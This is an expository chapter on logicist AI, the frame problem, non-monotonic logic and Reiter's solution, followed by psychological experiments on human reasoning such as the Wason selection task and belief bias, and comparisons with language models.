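Newell and Simon did not think that cognition is deduction, but McCarthy thought that deduction could give a machine common sense. In a 1959 paper, he proposed a program called the advice taker. Users would type in facts about the world as sentences of logic, and the program would deduce from them what to do. They could improve its behaviour just by telling it something new, without knowing how it worked.

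This was the beginning of logicist AI, which represents an AI system's knowledge as logical axioms and deduces conclusions from them. It is the most literal form of the reductionist program, because it treats an everyday decision as a proof like those in *Principia*, but with axioms about cars and airports.

In McCarthy's example, a man at his desk at home wants to get to the airport. The premises include that the desk and the car are at home, that the home and the airport are in the same county, and that one can walk around a home and drive around a county. The program would deduce that the man should walk to his car. McCarthy left out the premise that one can drive from the man's home to the airport, which follows from the others. A county with 1,000 known places has 499,500 pairs of places, and nobody has memorised a sentence about each pair.

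The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who heard McCarthy present the paper, said it belonged in a journal of "Half-Baked Ideas". He thought no sound deduction could lead to the conclusion, since it might be cheaper to take a taxi or better to cancel the flight. He also asked how a machine that stored millions of facts would find the few relevant to a given problem. McCarthy replied that he had simplified the example on purpose, to bring out the difficulties of principle. He had only a sketch of how to choose the facts, in which the program filed each fact under the goals it might serve. Philosophers returned to Bar-Hillel's question in the 1980s.

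### The frame problem

In 1969 McCarthy and the British researcher Patrick Hayes set out a logic of actions called the situation calculus. A situation is the complete state of the world at an instant. Nobody can describe a situation completely, so people state only some of the facts that hold in it. The expression Result(a, s) stands for the situation that follows when someone does action a in situation s.

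The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* uses an example about painting and moving an object. Suppose that a red box is in the house in the starting situation, S0. Someone paints it blue, which leads to situation S1, and then moves it to the garden, which leads to S2. One might begin with these axioms, in which x, c, p and s can be any object, colour, place and situation:

1. Colour(Box, Red, S0)
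2. Position(Box, House, S0)
3. Colour(x, c, Result(Paint(x, c), s))
4. Position(x, p, Result(Move(x, p), s))

By axiom 3, the box is blue in S1. By axiom 4, it is in the garden in S2. But it doesn't follow that the box is still blue in S2, because nothing in the axioms rules out a world where things change colour when people move them. To get the obvious conclusion, one has to add what McCarthy and Hayes called frame axioms:

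5. Colour(x, c, s) → Colour(x, c, Result(Move(x, p), s))
6. Position(x, p, s) → Position(x, p, Result(Paint(x, c), s))

McCarthy and Hayes ran into this difficulty while trying to prove that someone can start a conversation by looking up a number and dialling it. They had to add an axiom that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

Two extra axioms are easy to write, but the number grows quickly. With 100 actions and 500 facts that might change, there are 50,000 combinations of an action and a fact. If each action changes five facts, 500 axioms describe the changes and another 49,500 describe what stays the same. Brachman and Levesque (2003), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, put the number of axioms for what stays the same at about twice the number of combinations, because a fact that is false must also stay false. The frame problem is how to describe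 the effects of actions in logic without also writing out everything they leave unchanged.

Many frame axioms are also not quite true. An axiom may say that moving a box leaves its colour unchanged, but that is false if you move it into a vat of paint. McCarthy and Hayes found the same problem with axioms about what actions achieve. Dialling someone's number won't start a conversation if the telephone company printed the wrong number, the system is out of order, or the other person has suddenly fallen ill. One can exclude each case in the axiom, but there is always another. McCarthy and Hayes considered attaching a probability to every sentence, but objected that people seldom have the information to supply the numbers. They suggested instead, very tentatively, that the logic should have a way to express what normally happens.

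### Two early attacks

The first well-known attack came from outside the field. Britain's Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI, and published his report in 1973. Lighthill concluded that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. He blamed the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must search as its problems get bigger. He thought the programs that did well succeeded because their programmers had put in knowledge about one narrow subject. The Council afterwards concentrated its support for AI on a few universities. McCarthy replied that Lighthill had divided the field into automation, the study of the brain, and robots meant to link the two, which left no place for the study of problem solving in its own right. This is a fair complaint about the categories,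 but it doesn't answer the point about search, and programs that used resolution were producing thousands of useless clauses.

A year later Minsky, who had helped found the field with McCarthy, attacked the use of logic itself. In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, Minsky (1974) argued that most theories in AI and psychology had broken thought into pieces that were too small. He proposed larger structures called frames, which are unrelated to the frame problem. A frame for a child's birthday party, for example, would include a cake, presents and games by default, which a person would revise on learning that a particular party was different.

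In an appendix, Minsky argued that logic is poorly suited to representing "approximations to solutions", which he considered vital because thinking starts from imperfect plans and gradually improves them. He also observed that adding axioms to a logical system allows more conclusions but never removes any, so one can't tell the system which conclusions not to draw. He thought consistency was neither necessary nor desirable in a developing mind, which directly contradicted Hilbert's minimum requirement.

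Others at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology shared his view. *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge* reports that a decade of experience had shown uniform search and logical techniques to be "hopelessly inefficient" on complex problems that need a lot of knowledge. Engineers could work on speed, but Minsky's point about conclusions concerned the definition of proof, and the logicists responded by changing the logic.

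### Conclusions that one can withdraw

Classical logic is monotonic, which means that whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when one adds more. Everyday reasoning is not. *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (Hanks and McDermott, 1986) gives the example of a student who meets an adviser on typical Thursdays. The student can't prove that next Thursday will be typical, but assumes it will be because there is no reason to think otherwise, and drops the assumption on hearing that the adviser will be away.

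Around 1980 several researchers devised non-monotonic logics, in which one can withdraw a conclusion after learning more. According to the philosopher John Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning*, the frame problem led them to the idea, and they did not know that philosophers had been writing about such reasoning since the 1950s.

Raymond Reiter's version, default logic, adds rules of the form "if you believe A, and B is consistent with what you believe, conclude C". Two such rules can conflict, for example if Quakers are typically pacifists, Republicans typically are not, and Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. Applying either rule blocks the other, so there are two acceptable sets of beliefs, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he isn't. Hanks and McDermott count something as a conclusion only if it belongs to every acceptable set, so nothing follows about whether Nixon is a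 pacifist, which seems right.

In McCarthy's version, circumscription, one writes a general rule with an exception for "abnormal" cases, then assumes that there are no more abnormal cases than the axioms require. More exactly, one considers every possible state of affairs that fits the axioms and discards any whose abnormalities include all those of another and at least one more. Whatever is true in all the remaining states is a conclusion.

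Circumscription seemed to solve the frame problem. A single axiom, that a fact stays true after an event unless it is abnormal with respect to that event, could replace 49,500 frame axioms. Circumscription would then minimise the abnormalities.

### The Yale shooting problem

Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, both at Yale, tested this proposal on a very short story. Someone loads a gun, waits for a while, and then shoots a person. They used four axioms, which in words are:

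1. The person is alive in S0.
2. After Load, the gun is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded, then after Shoot the person is dead, and being alive is abnormal with respect to that shot.
4. A fact that is true before an event is true after it, unless the fact is abnormal with respect to that event.

No axiom covers waiting, because nothing happens during it. Readers of the story conclude that the gun stays loaded and the person dies, but another sequence of events also fits the axioms.

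| Situation | Expected history | Other history |
|---|---|---|
| S0, at the start | alive | alive |
| S1, after Load | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| S2, after Wait | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| S3, after Shoot | dead | alive |
| The one abnormality | the shot ends the person's life | the wait unloads the gun |

Every history must contain at least one abnormality. The gun is loaded in S1. If it is still loaded in S2, then the shot is abnormal by axiom 3, and if it isn't, then the wait is abnormal by axiom 4. The two histories in the table have exactly one abnormality each, and the abnormalities are different, so circumscription keeps both histories. We therefore can't conclude whether the person is alive or dead in S3.

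Hanks and McDermott found the same result in Reiter's default logic and in the non-monotonic logic that McDermott had helped to invent. They explained that it depends on the order in which one makes assumptions. A person who starts at S0 and assumes at each step that nothing unusual happens will reach the expected history. Someone who starts at the end, by assuming that the shot doesn't kill, has to conclude that the gun became unloaded for no known reason. People reason forward in time here, but these logics ignore the order of events.

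Yoav Shoham proposed requiring the logic to put abnormalities as late as possible. That gives the right result for the shooting. But as Hanks and McDermott point out, if several years passed between the loading and the shot, it would be reasonable to think that the gun was no longer loaded. The rule also gives odd explanations. If you leave your car in the street for a week and it is gone when you come back, the rule implies that the thief came at the last possible moment.

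Their deeper objection was that the rule about time came from thinking about the problem, not from logic. People first decide which conclusions are reasonable, then look for a logical formula that produces them. Such formulas add nothing and usually end up as "hopefully harmless decorations" on the real theory. McCarthy accepted that circumscription did not do what he wanted in cases like this, but he was unsure whether the fault lay in the logic or in the axioms.

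The paper won an award and was influential. Three years later, Baker and Ginsberg began *Temporal Projection and Explanation* by remarking that so many responses had appeared that it was hard to imagine what another could contribute. Their own response was based on the idea that whether a situation is abnormal should not depend on how it came about.

### McDermott changes his mind

In *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987), McDermott rejected the logicist approach he had followed for years. The logicists had planned to write down what everyone knows before worrying about the programs that would use it. Deduction made this plan possible, because one can work out what follows from a set of axioms without a program. McDermott argued that little had come of the plan because most thinking isn't even approximately deductive. Someone who explains why the car won't start, or plans a holiday, reaches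 conclusions that could be false even though everything they started from is true. He concluded that without deduction there is no way to judge written knowledge apart from the program that uses it.

The journal printed replies from other researchers, who disagreed with McDermott in opposite directions. Doyle (1987), who had worked with McDermott on non-monotonic logic, largely accepted the critique in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, thought McDermott had not gone far enough, and compared him to a child who has found out that there is no Santa Claus and hopes that someone will prove him wrong. Israel (1987), in *On McDermott's First Critique*, wanted to know first what logicism was supposed to be. Israel also compared McDermott to a disillusioned Communist, but admitted that he was too reasonable for the comparison to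 fit.

In his *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), McCarthy himself conceded that Hayes's attempt to put everyday physics into axioms, one of the critique's main examples, was on the wrong track. He thought most everyday reasoning didn't need Hayes's machinery about regions of space and time, but admitted that it wasn't obvious how to set up a better framework.

McDermott seems to be right that much everyday reasoning isn't deduction, which is a serious objection to logicist AI as a theory of thinking. It is a weaker objection to logicist AI as engineering, since a robot's designer may be content to use deduction to predict what the robot's actions will do and leave the guesswork to other programs. The Yale shooting problem, which had done much to discourage McDermott, was later solved in ordinary logic.

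### Reiter's solution

Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, went back to monotonic logic and changed the axioms. Brachman and Levesque explain his method with the example of broken objects. Suppose the axioms mention two ways for an object to become broken: someone drops it when it is fragile, or a bomb explodes next to it. They mention one way for it to become unbroken, which is that someone repairs it. Reiter's step is to assume that there are no other ways. If an object was whole and is now broken, then someone dropped it or a bomb went off. If it was broken and is now whole, someone repaired it. One can put all of this into a single axiom, in which a is any action:

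x is broken after a if and only if

- a is dropping x, and x is fragile; or
- a is exploding a bomb that is next to x; or
- x was already broken, and a is not repairing x.

In general, a fact is true after an action exactly when the action made it true, or it was already true and the action did not make it false. Axioms of this form are called successor state axioms. If we also state that telephoning is a different action from dropping, exploding and repairing, the axiom above implies that talking on the telephone doesn't break a vase, so no separate frame axiom about telephoning is needed.

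The same method deals with the Yale shooting. The gun is loaded after an action if and only if the action was loading it, or it was already loaded and the action was not unloading it. The person is alive after an action if and only if they were alive before and the action was not shooting them with a loaded gun. Waiting is not unloading, so we can deduce, without counting abnormalities, that the gun is still loaded in S2 and the person is dead in S3.

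With 100 actions and 500 facts, Reiter needs 500 successor state axioms, another 100 to state when each action is possible, and statements that differently named actions are different. The axioms stay short if few actions affect each fact. Earlier researchers had used part of the idea, reasoning for example that if a robot was holding something and no longer is, it must have put it down or dropped it. *Explanation Closure, Action Closure* calls Reiter's version an "elegant and useful extension" of this approach.

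Reiter described his solution in the subtitle as simple "(sometimes)". It requires every action to have a definite result, so it can't handle a coin toss, which can land heads or tails. It also needs further work to handle indirect effects, such as a spoon moving because someone moves the cup it is in. *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* (Thielscher, 1999) adds that successor state axioms solve only the problem of representation. A problem of inference remains, because a program checking whether the gun is loaded after a thousand irrelevant actions may have to carry that fact through every step.

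The solution also has a less obvious drawback. The assumption that the list of causes is complete takes the place of non-monotonic logic, and the person who writes the axioms has to make it. If it turns out that frost also breaks vases, one can't just tell the program so, as one could have told the advice taker, and someone has to rewrite the axiom. Still, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical frame problem as "more-or-less solved", by Reiter's method and several others, and few people who work on it would disagree.

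### How to tell what is relevant

Philosophers meant something broader by the frame problem. In 1978 Dennett raised it as the question of how a creature with many beliefs keeps them roughly true when it acts. In a later essay he told a story about three robots, each of which has to save its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, and the first robot pulls the wagon out. The bomb is on the wagon too, and although the robot knows this, it hasn't worked out that the bomb will come along. The designers build a second robot that deduces the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off just after it has proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. They teach a third robot to separate relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it sits outside the room, busy ignoring thousands of consequences it has found irrelevant.

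Reiter's axioms don't help the third robot, because they only shorten the statement of what an action does. The robot still has to decide which consequences are worth working out. McDermott described the usual practice in AI as the "sleeping dog" strategy, in which the program changes the facts that an action directly affects and leaves all the others as they were. This is fast, but the program may not account for the spoon in the cup.

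Fodor argued that no such rule can work in general, because anything a person knows might turn out to be relevant to anything else. He compared this to science, where evidence for a theory can come from anywhere. He called the frame problem "Hamlet's problem", the problem of when to stop thinking. Considering only what is relevant is difficult because relevance depends on the task. If a robot takes a cup from a cupboard to make tea, it matters that the robot can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf is now clear. Rules for recognising the task would in turn need a wider context, and the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw no end to this regress.

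Fodor also questioned the assumption that most properties stay the same when something happens. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is switched on. Switching it off then changes a property of every particle in the universe. The example shows that the assumption is true only of the properties people normally care about, and logic alone doesn't determine which those are. It isn't an objection to Reiter, because a logician can describe the change in one short axiom.

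One reply to Fodor is that people don't solve the problem either. They often overlook consequences, as beginners at chess do, and a machine would only need to do as well as people. Fodor answered that this doesn't explain how people overlook mostly the right things. He could add that fast search doesn't explain it either, because a search engine can instantly find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but only after someone thinks to look for them together.

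Fodor's argument is strongest against a system that stores its knowledge as separate sentences and must choose among them by rule. It doesn't show that such a system is impossible, because the rules may exist even though nobody has found them. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, considers the philosophers' objections only superficially related to the original problem, and Hayes also resisted the wider reading. They are right about the history. But Bar-Hillel asked how the advice taker would choose its premises ten years before the frame problem was named, and solving the narrow problem does not answer his question.

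### Cyc

The longest test of McCarthy's proposal began in 1984, when the American researcher Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in Austin, Texas. His team set out to write by hand the knowledge that encyclopedias leave out because every reader already has it, such as the fact that dead people don't buy things. Lenat expected that with enough of this knowledge the system could learn the rest by reading. In 1986 he estimated that this would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By 2017 the team had written about 24.5 million rules and other statements, which took well over a thousand person-years.

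Cyc moved away from the original idea of logicist AI in two ways. The team gave up trying to make all the axioms consistent with one another, because people accept that Dracula is a vampire and also that there are no vampires. Instead, they divided the axioms into thousands of contexts, each meant to be consistent on its own. They also found that a general theorem prover was far too slow, so they wrote more than a thousand special-purpose reasoning modules, each good at one type of problem. These changes support Minsky's view on consistency and Lighthill's on search, although Cyc still stored its knowledge as logical sentences.

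Cyc found some commercial and government customers but never became able to educate itself. In a 2025 obituary of the project, Yuxi Liu estimated that it had cost about $200 million and found no evidence that it had become generally intelligent. Cyc's failure doesn't prove that common sense can't be written as axioms. Its company published little, so outsiders could seldom test it, and nobody knows how many axioms would be enough. But by the time Lenat died in 2023, neural networks trained on ordinary text could answer most of the everyday questions Cyc had been built for, without hand-written axioms.

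In his last paper, written with the psychologist Gary Marcus in 2023, Lenat argued that the two approaches needed each other. He thought neural networks were fluent but made things up, whereas Cyc could produce a chain of reasoning that a person could check step by step.

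## Experiments on whether people reason by logic

McDermott's evidence that everyday thinking isn't deductive came from the failure of AI projects. Psychologists had been studying people's thinking directly for decades. Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, recalls that early research assumed people use the rules of the propositional calculus, as Piaget thought adults do. These rules depend only on the form of sentences. If people use them, two problems of the same form should be about equally hard, whatever they are about. People who draw a valid conclusion from some premises should also still draw it when they learn another premise. Experimenters have tested both predictions.

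### Wason's four cards

The British psychologist Peter Wason devised the best-known test, the selection task, in 1966. The experimenter lays out four cards and explains that each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides are:

D, F, 3, 7

The rule is that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. The participant must choose only the cards that need to be turned over to find out whether the rule is true of these four.

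The right answer is to turn over the D and the 7. The rule is false if the D has a number other than 3 on its back, or if the 7 has a D on its back. Many people want to turn over the 3, but nothing on its back could break the rule, because the rule allows a 3 to be paired with any letter.

Wason and his colleagues first gave problems of this form to 128 students, and five got the answer right, according to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*. Of the students, 46 per cent chose the equivalents of the D and the 3, and 33 per cent chose only the equivalent of the D. Wason tried explaining with examples that the rule doesn't work backwards, but very few people improved.

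In *The Wason Selection Task* (2017), Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird pooled 228 experiments from the next fifty years, and they published the full analysis in 2018. They sorted the experiments by type of rule: abstract rules like Wason's, everyday rules (such as which transport people take to which town), and social rules about what people may or must do. The table gives percentages, with the cards replaced by their equivalents in Wason's experiment.

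| Cards chosen | Abstract rules (104 experiments) | Everyday rules (44) | Social rules (80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 36 | 23 | 13 |
| D and 3 | 39 | 37 | 19 |
| D, 3 and 7 | 5 | 11 | 4 |
| D and 7 (correct) | 19 | 29 | 64 |

These figures slightly overstate how well people did, because they leave out everyone who made a rarer choice. In one experiment with 351 participants, 20 chose the correct pair. That is 9 per cent of those who made one of the four choices in the table, but 6 per cent of all participants. People choosing at random from the sixteen possible selections would do about as well.

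Some correct answers don't involve logic either. The British psychologist Jonathan Evans noticed that people tend to pick the cards a rule mentions. If the rule is "if there is a D, then there is not a 3", the D and the 3 are the correct cards, and many people choose them.

But people can quickly learn what the test requires. In another version, they make a series of choices and find out after each one what was on the other side of the card. According to the summary of the 2018 analysis reproduced in *50 years of the selection task* (Khemlani, 2018), people switched from looking for examples of the rule to looking for counterexamples. So they can use the right method, but most don't think of it when they have one attempt at an unfamiliar puzzle.

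### Beer, postage and cheating

In the early 1970s British students did much better with rules about travel and about postage on sealed letters. People seemed able to use logic when they cared about the subject. But Richard Griggs and James Cox did not get the same improvement when they gave the same problems to American students in 1982, according to Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics*. The results for the postage rule probably differed because Britain had a cheaper rate for unsealed mail, so British students already knew what a violation looked like.

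Griggs and Cox then asked people to imagine being a police officer in a bar. The rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Each card stood for one customer, with a drink on one side and an age on the other:

drinking beer, drinking Coke, 25 years old, 16 years old

The correct cards are the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, which correspond to the D and the 7. About three-quarters of participants chose them, according to Nautilus.

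Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed in 1985 that people approach such problems with "pragmatic reasoning schemas", sets of rules learned from experience with permissions, obligations and causes. The permission schema has four rules, one of which is that if the precondition is not satisfied, the action must not be taken. Someone who recognises the beer rule as a permission can apply this rule directly to the 16-year-old. *Evoking the Permission Schema* (Kroger, Cheng and Holyoak, 1993) describes these rules as intermediate in generality between the rules of logic and memories of particular cases. A training experiment supports the theory, since teaching people about obligations improved their performance on the selection task but teaching them formal rules of inference did not.

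Leda Cosmides, an American psychologist, had a more specific theory. She argued that cooperation could evolve only if people could detect cheats, so natural selection should have given people a special ability to notice those who take a benefit without paying its cost. Looking for cheats does not always lead to the logically correct answer. A cheat breaks the rule "if you take the benefit, you pay the cost", but not the reversed rule "if you pay the cost, you take the benefit", which covers only people who pay. Someone looking for cheats would choose the same cards for both rules. Cosmides reported that all eight of her critical tests supported her theory against those based on familiarity or on schemas.

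Cheng and Holyoak (1989) replied that Cosmides had misdescribed their theory as only about permission, and disputed her evidence that social exchange makes the difference. Dan Sperber and colleagues found in 1995 that many more people chose the right cards when the problem made a counterexample relevant and easy to imagine, even if it involved no exchange. *Does the selection task detect cheater-detection?* argues that Cosmides's hypothesis remains untested, because almost all the evidence comes from the selection task.

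The beer problem also sets a different task from Wason's. The police officer takes the rule for granted and checks whether customers obey it, while Wason's participants have to find out whether the rule is true. The travel rules allow a fairer comparison because participants have to test whether they are true. For everyday rules like these, the share of correct answers rises from 19 per cent to 29. Content therefore matters, but the difference between 19 and 64 per cent exaggerates its effect.

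Knowledge also affects reasoning about subjects as abstract as mathematics. *Knowledge of Examples Affects Conditional Reasoning with Mathematical Content* (2025) reports that people reasoned better from "if" statements about algebra after being taught more examples. This would be surprising if they were only applying rules to the form of the statements.

### When the conclusion looks false

A syllogism is an argument with two premises that link three categories. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave students arguments with premises such as these:

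1. No addictive things are inexpensive.
2. Some cigarettes are inexpensive.

It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, since the cheap ones can't be, but most people find this hard to believe. It does not follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, because the premises allow every addictive thing to be an expensive cigarette, yet this conclusion is obviously true in real life. The table shows the percentage of students who thought each type of conclusion followed.

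| Conclusion | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64) | Experiment 3 (32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and believable | 92 | 86 | 91 |
| Valid but unbelievable | 46 | 62 | 53 |
| Invalid but believable | 92 | 66 | 67 |
| Invalid and unbelievable | 8 | 13 | 6 |

Psychologists call this effect belief bias. The students took some account of logic, since they accepted unbelievable conclusions far more often when these were valid. But in the third experiment, the instructions stressed twice that students should answer "yes" only if the conclusion followed logically, and two-thirds still accepted invalid conclusions that they believed.

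In the second experiment, 48 of the students explained their answers aloud. Of the 29 who accepted a valid but unbelievable conclusion, 24 mentioned both premises, while only one of the 19 who rejected it did. The students who accepted it therefore seem to have reasoned from the premises, though they may have mentioned them only to justify an answer they had already chosen, and the pattern was weaker in the third experiment. The students also did not divide neatly into logical and illogical reasoners. In the third experiment, each student judged two valid but unbelievable conclusions, and their answer to one did not predict their answer to the other. Evans and colleagues concluded that logic and belief compete within each person.

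### Withdrawing a valid inference

Byrne (1989), in *Suppressing valid inferences with conditionals*, tested modus ponens itself, the step from X and X → Y to Y. Her participants read two premises:

1. She will study late in the library if she has an essay to write.
2. She has an essay to write.

Nearly everyone accepted the conclusion that she will study late in the library. Byrne added a third premise, "If the library stays open, she will study late in the library". Only 38 per cent then accepted it, according to *Conditionals, Context, and the Suppression Effect*, although the conclusion still follows in the propositional calculus.

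The effect depends on what the new premise is about. "If she has an exam, she will study late in the library" has the same form as the sentence about opening hours, but it doesn't make people withdraw the conclusion. An exam is another reason to go to the library, while a closed library would prevent her from studying there.

Byrne's participants may not have broken any rule. They probably took the third premise to mean that the first was incomplete, and reasoned from "if she has an essay to write and the library is open, she will study late there". On that reading, the conclusion doesn't follow without the further premise that the library is open. The experiment leaves open whether people have a mental rule for modus ponens, but it shows that they use their knowledge of libraries to decide what the premises are. Later experimenters found that the size of the effect also depends on which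 answers people can choose from.

People were withdrawing a conclusion after learning more, which is what McCarthy and Reiter had designed their non-monotonic logics to do.

### Four explanations of the same mistake

These findings have led to several rival theories of reasoning. The theories are easiest to compare by how each explains why someone shown D, F, 3 and 7 fails to choose the 7.

The American psychologists Martin Braine and Lance Rips held that people do have rules of inference in their heads, though not those of a logic textbook. Rips wrote a program, PSYCOP, that works from such rules. The supplement to the 2018 analysis, *On selecting evidence to test hypotheses*, explains how it deals with each card:

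- **D:** modus ponens applies, so the program infers that there should be a 3 on the back, and it selects the card.
- **F and 3:** no rule applies, so it does not select them. A person who chooses the 3 has assumed that the rule also works backwards.
- **7:** it would have to infer that there is no D on the back. It has a rule for this, but can use the rule only to check a conclusion that it already has in mind, and nobody has supplied one.

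Someone who happens to imagine a D on the back of the 7 has a conclusion to check, and so chooses correctly. This fits a finding that people do better when the experimenter asks them to list what might be on the backs of the cards. But Rips offered the theory only for the abstract task, because he was unsure how to handle the effects of content.

The British psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird thinks that people reason without rules of inference. They understand a sentence by imagining a situation in which it is true, which he calls a mental model. The rule about D and 3 makes people imagine a card with a D and a 3. Some then choose the D, and those who also read the model in the other direction add the 3. People with partial insight consider all four cards and may add the 7 because it could falsify the rule. Those with complete insight choose only the cards that could falsify it. On this theory,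 belief bias and the beer problem have the same explanation, since knowledge of the subject makes counterexamples easier or harder to imagine.

Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in 1994 that the usual choices aren't mistakes. They thought that people take the rule to mean that 3s are much more likely with Ds than without them, and choose the cards from which they can expect to learn most about whether this is true. For example, a pack might have a D on a tenth of its cards and a 3 on a fifth, and you might think it equally likely that the rule has no exceptions or that letters and numbers are unrelated.

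If you turn over the D and find a 3, the probability of the rule rises from 1/2 to 5/6, and if you find anything else, it falls to zero. On average, this removes 0.61 of the one bit of uncertainty you started with. The same calculation gives 0.15 bits for the 3, 0.05 for the 7 and 0.01 for the F. The 7 is a poor choice because Ds are rare, so you would probably find another letter and learn little. For the same reason, examining things that aren't black is a poor way to test whether ravens are black.

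*Optimal data selection*, a later paper on the theory, concludes that the most frequent choices are rational by this standard. However, Wason asked only about the four cards on the table, not about a larger pack. Masasi Hattori, who improved the theory's mathematics in 2002, found that most of his participants were not sensitive to the probabilities.

Keith Stenning and Michiel van Lambalgen (2008) also defended the participants, but argued that psychologists had assumed the wrong logic. They talked to participants during the task and found that people understood it in many ways. Some thought that the rule might allow exceptions, in which case a single bad card would not refute it. Some chose only the D, thinking that if it refuted the rule there would be no need to turn over anything else. Others suspected that the rule had to be true because the experimenter wouldn't lie. These difficulties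 don't arise in the bar, where the rule is not in doubt. The theory explains why the beer problem is easier, but it is hard to test because it gives no way to predict how a given person will interpret the task.

Ragni and colleagues tried to reduce the number of theories by checking whether people choose each card separately. They used Shannon's measure of how unpredictable a set of choices is,

H = −Σ P log₂ P

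where P is the proportion of people who make a given selection. In the experiment with 351 participants, H was 2.8 bits. The researchers then simulated it 10,000 times, keeping the popularity of each card but choosing the cards independently. The simulations averaged 3.13 bits, and none was as low as 2.8, so people must be choosing some cards because of others. The same was true in most of the experiments. This counts against several theories, including Hattori's version of Oaksford and Chater's.

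The two remaining theories were Johnson-Laird's and the theory in *The Abstract Selection Task* (Klauer, Stahl and Erdfelder, 2007) that people sometimes infer and sometimes guess. Johnson-Laird's fitted the data better. But he helped judge the comparison, and the test was not demanding, because four percentages that add up to 100 contain only three independent numbers and his model has three adjustable settings. David Kellen and Klauer, in an abstract that *Ragni and Johnson-Laird ask* (2020) reprints, object that different settings fit equally well and that the model often fails to fit the data. Ragni and Johnson-Laird defended their analysis, and the dispute continues.

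### Deduction and computation

The experiments make it very unlikely that people reason mainly by applying the rules of the propositional calculus to the form of sentences. Piaget's account of adult reasoning therefore fails, and so does the claim that cognition is logical deduction. Logic may still play some part in reasoning, since people accept valid arguments more often than invalid ones.

These experiments do not affect the claim that cognition is computation, because all the rival theories are computational. PSYCOP is a computer program, and Ragni and colleagues have programmed Johnson-Laird's theory too. They hold that any theory of thinking should be an effective procedure. Oaksford and Chater describe a calculation, though not the steps by which a brain might carry it out. Cosmides presented her theory of cheating as a "computational theory" in Marr's sense, meaning a description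 of the problem the mind has to solve.

These results are not evidence for computationalism, however, because whatever cards people had chosen, someone could have written a program that chose the same ones. The experiments can only help psychologists decide between programs.

The classical view, which holds that people think in sentences in the head, is more vulnerable. It fits Braine and Rips's theory well, but a mental model is more like a diagram than a sentence, and weighing probabilities may not require sentences. If either the mental model theory or the probabilistic theory is right, much of human reasoning doesn't work the way Fodor supposed.

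### Language models on the same tests

Language models are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen et al., 2024) reports that these models do better on syllogisms and the selection task when the content agrees with what people believe. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites similar results for other rules of the propositional calculus. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on the selection task with rules like the one about beer.

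The newer models are much more logical. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models, and 12 of them were more accurate when the logically correct answer agreed with common belief. The table compares the percentage of correct answers from four of these models with that from the students in Evans and colleagues' second experiment, who were given different problems.

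| | Logic agrees with belief | Logic conflicts with belief |
|---|---|---|
| Students (1983) | 87 | 48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0 | 35.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3 | 53.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7 | 91.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0 | 98.6 |

The two Llama models resemble the students quite closely, but this is weak evidence that people and models reason in the same way. The models learned from text that people wrote, so they may have picked up human beliefs and mistakes without the processes that cause them in people. The text probably also included discussions of Wason's task. Some of the bias may also come from training models to produce answers people like, a stage that has no close human equivalent. *BIS Reasoning 1.0* (2025), a set of Japanese syllogisms that conflict with belief, suggests that this training may reinforce the models' tendency to agree with what people believe.

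Language models weaken one argument about human reasoning. Cosmides inferred that people have a specialised ability because they reason better about some subjects than others. But a language model's reasoning also depends on the subject, even though nobody builds in special procedures for particular subjects. Such differences are therefore not enough to show that people evolved a module for a subject, although the models could have learned the effects of such a module from human writing.

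Language models also show that computation can be very different from deduction. Llama 3.2 3B runs entirely on exact arithmetic in a digital computer, but it gets wrong nearly two-thirds of the syllogisms in which logic conflicts with belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro makes hardly any of these errors, so it reasons better than the students but is a worse model of them. Simon and Newell thought a chess program with a perfect memory was a poor theory of a chess player for the same reason.

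## Rules, skill and practice: Wittgenstein, Dreyfus and after

Rips's inner rules and Johnson-Laird's mental models are rival theories of reasoning, but both describe a process in one person's head that a computer could carry out. The Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who taught at Cambridge in the 1930s and 1940s, objected to this kind of explanation. He held that people follow rules as part of practices, such as counting and measuring, that they learn from others. If he was right, nothing that happens in a person's head is enough by itself to make them a rule-follower, so an inner program cannot explain what following a rule is.

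### A pupil who adds two

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines a teacher who has taught a pupil to write 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, and has tested him on numbers below 1,000. Asked to go further, the pupil writes 1,000, 1,004, 1,008. When the teacher objects, the pupil insists that he went on in the same way. He may have understood "add 2" as others would understand "add 2 up to 1,000, 4 up to 2,000, 6 up to 3,000", a rule that also fits everything he wrote during his training.

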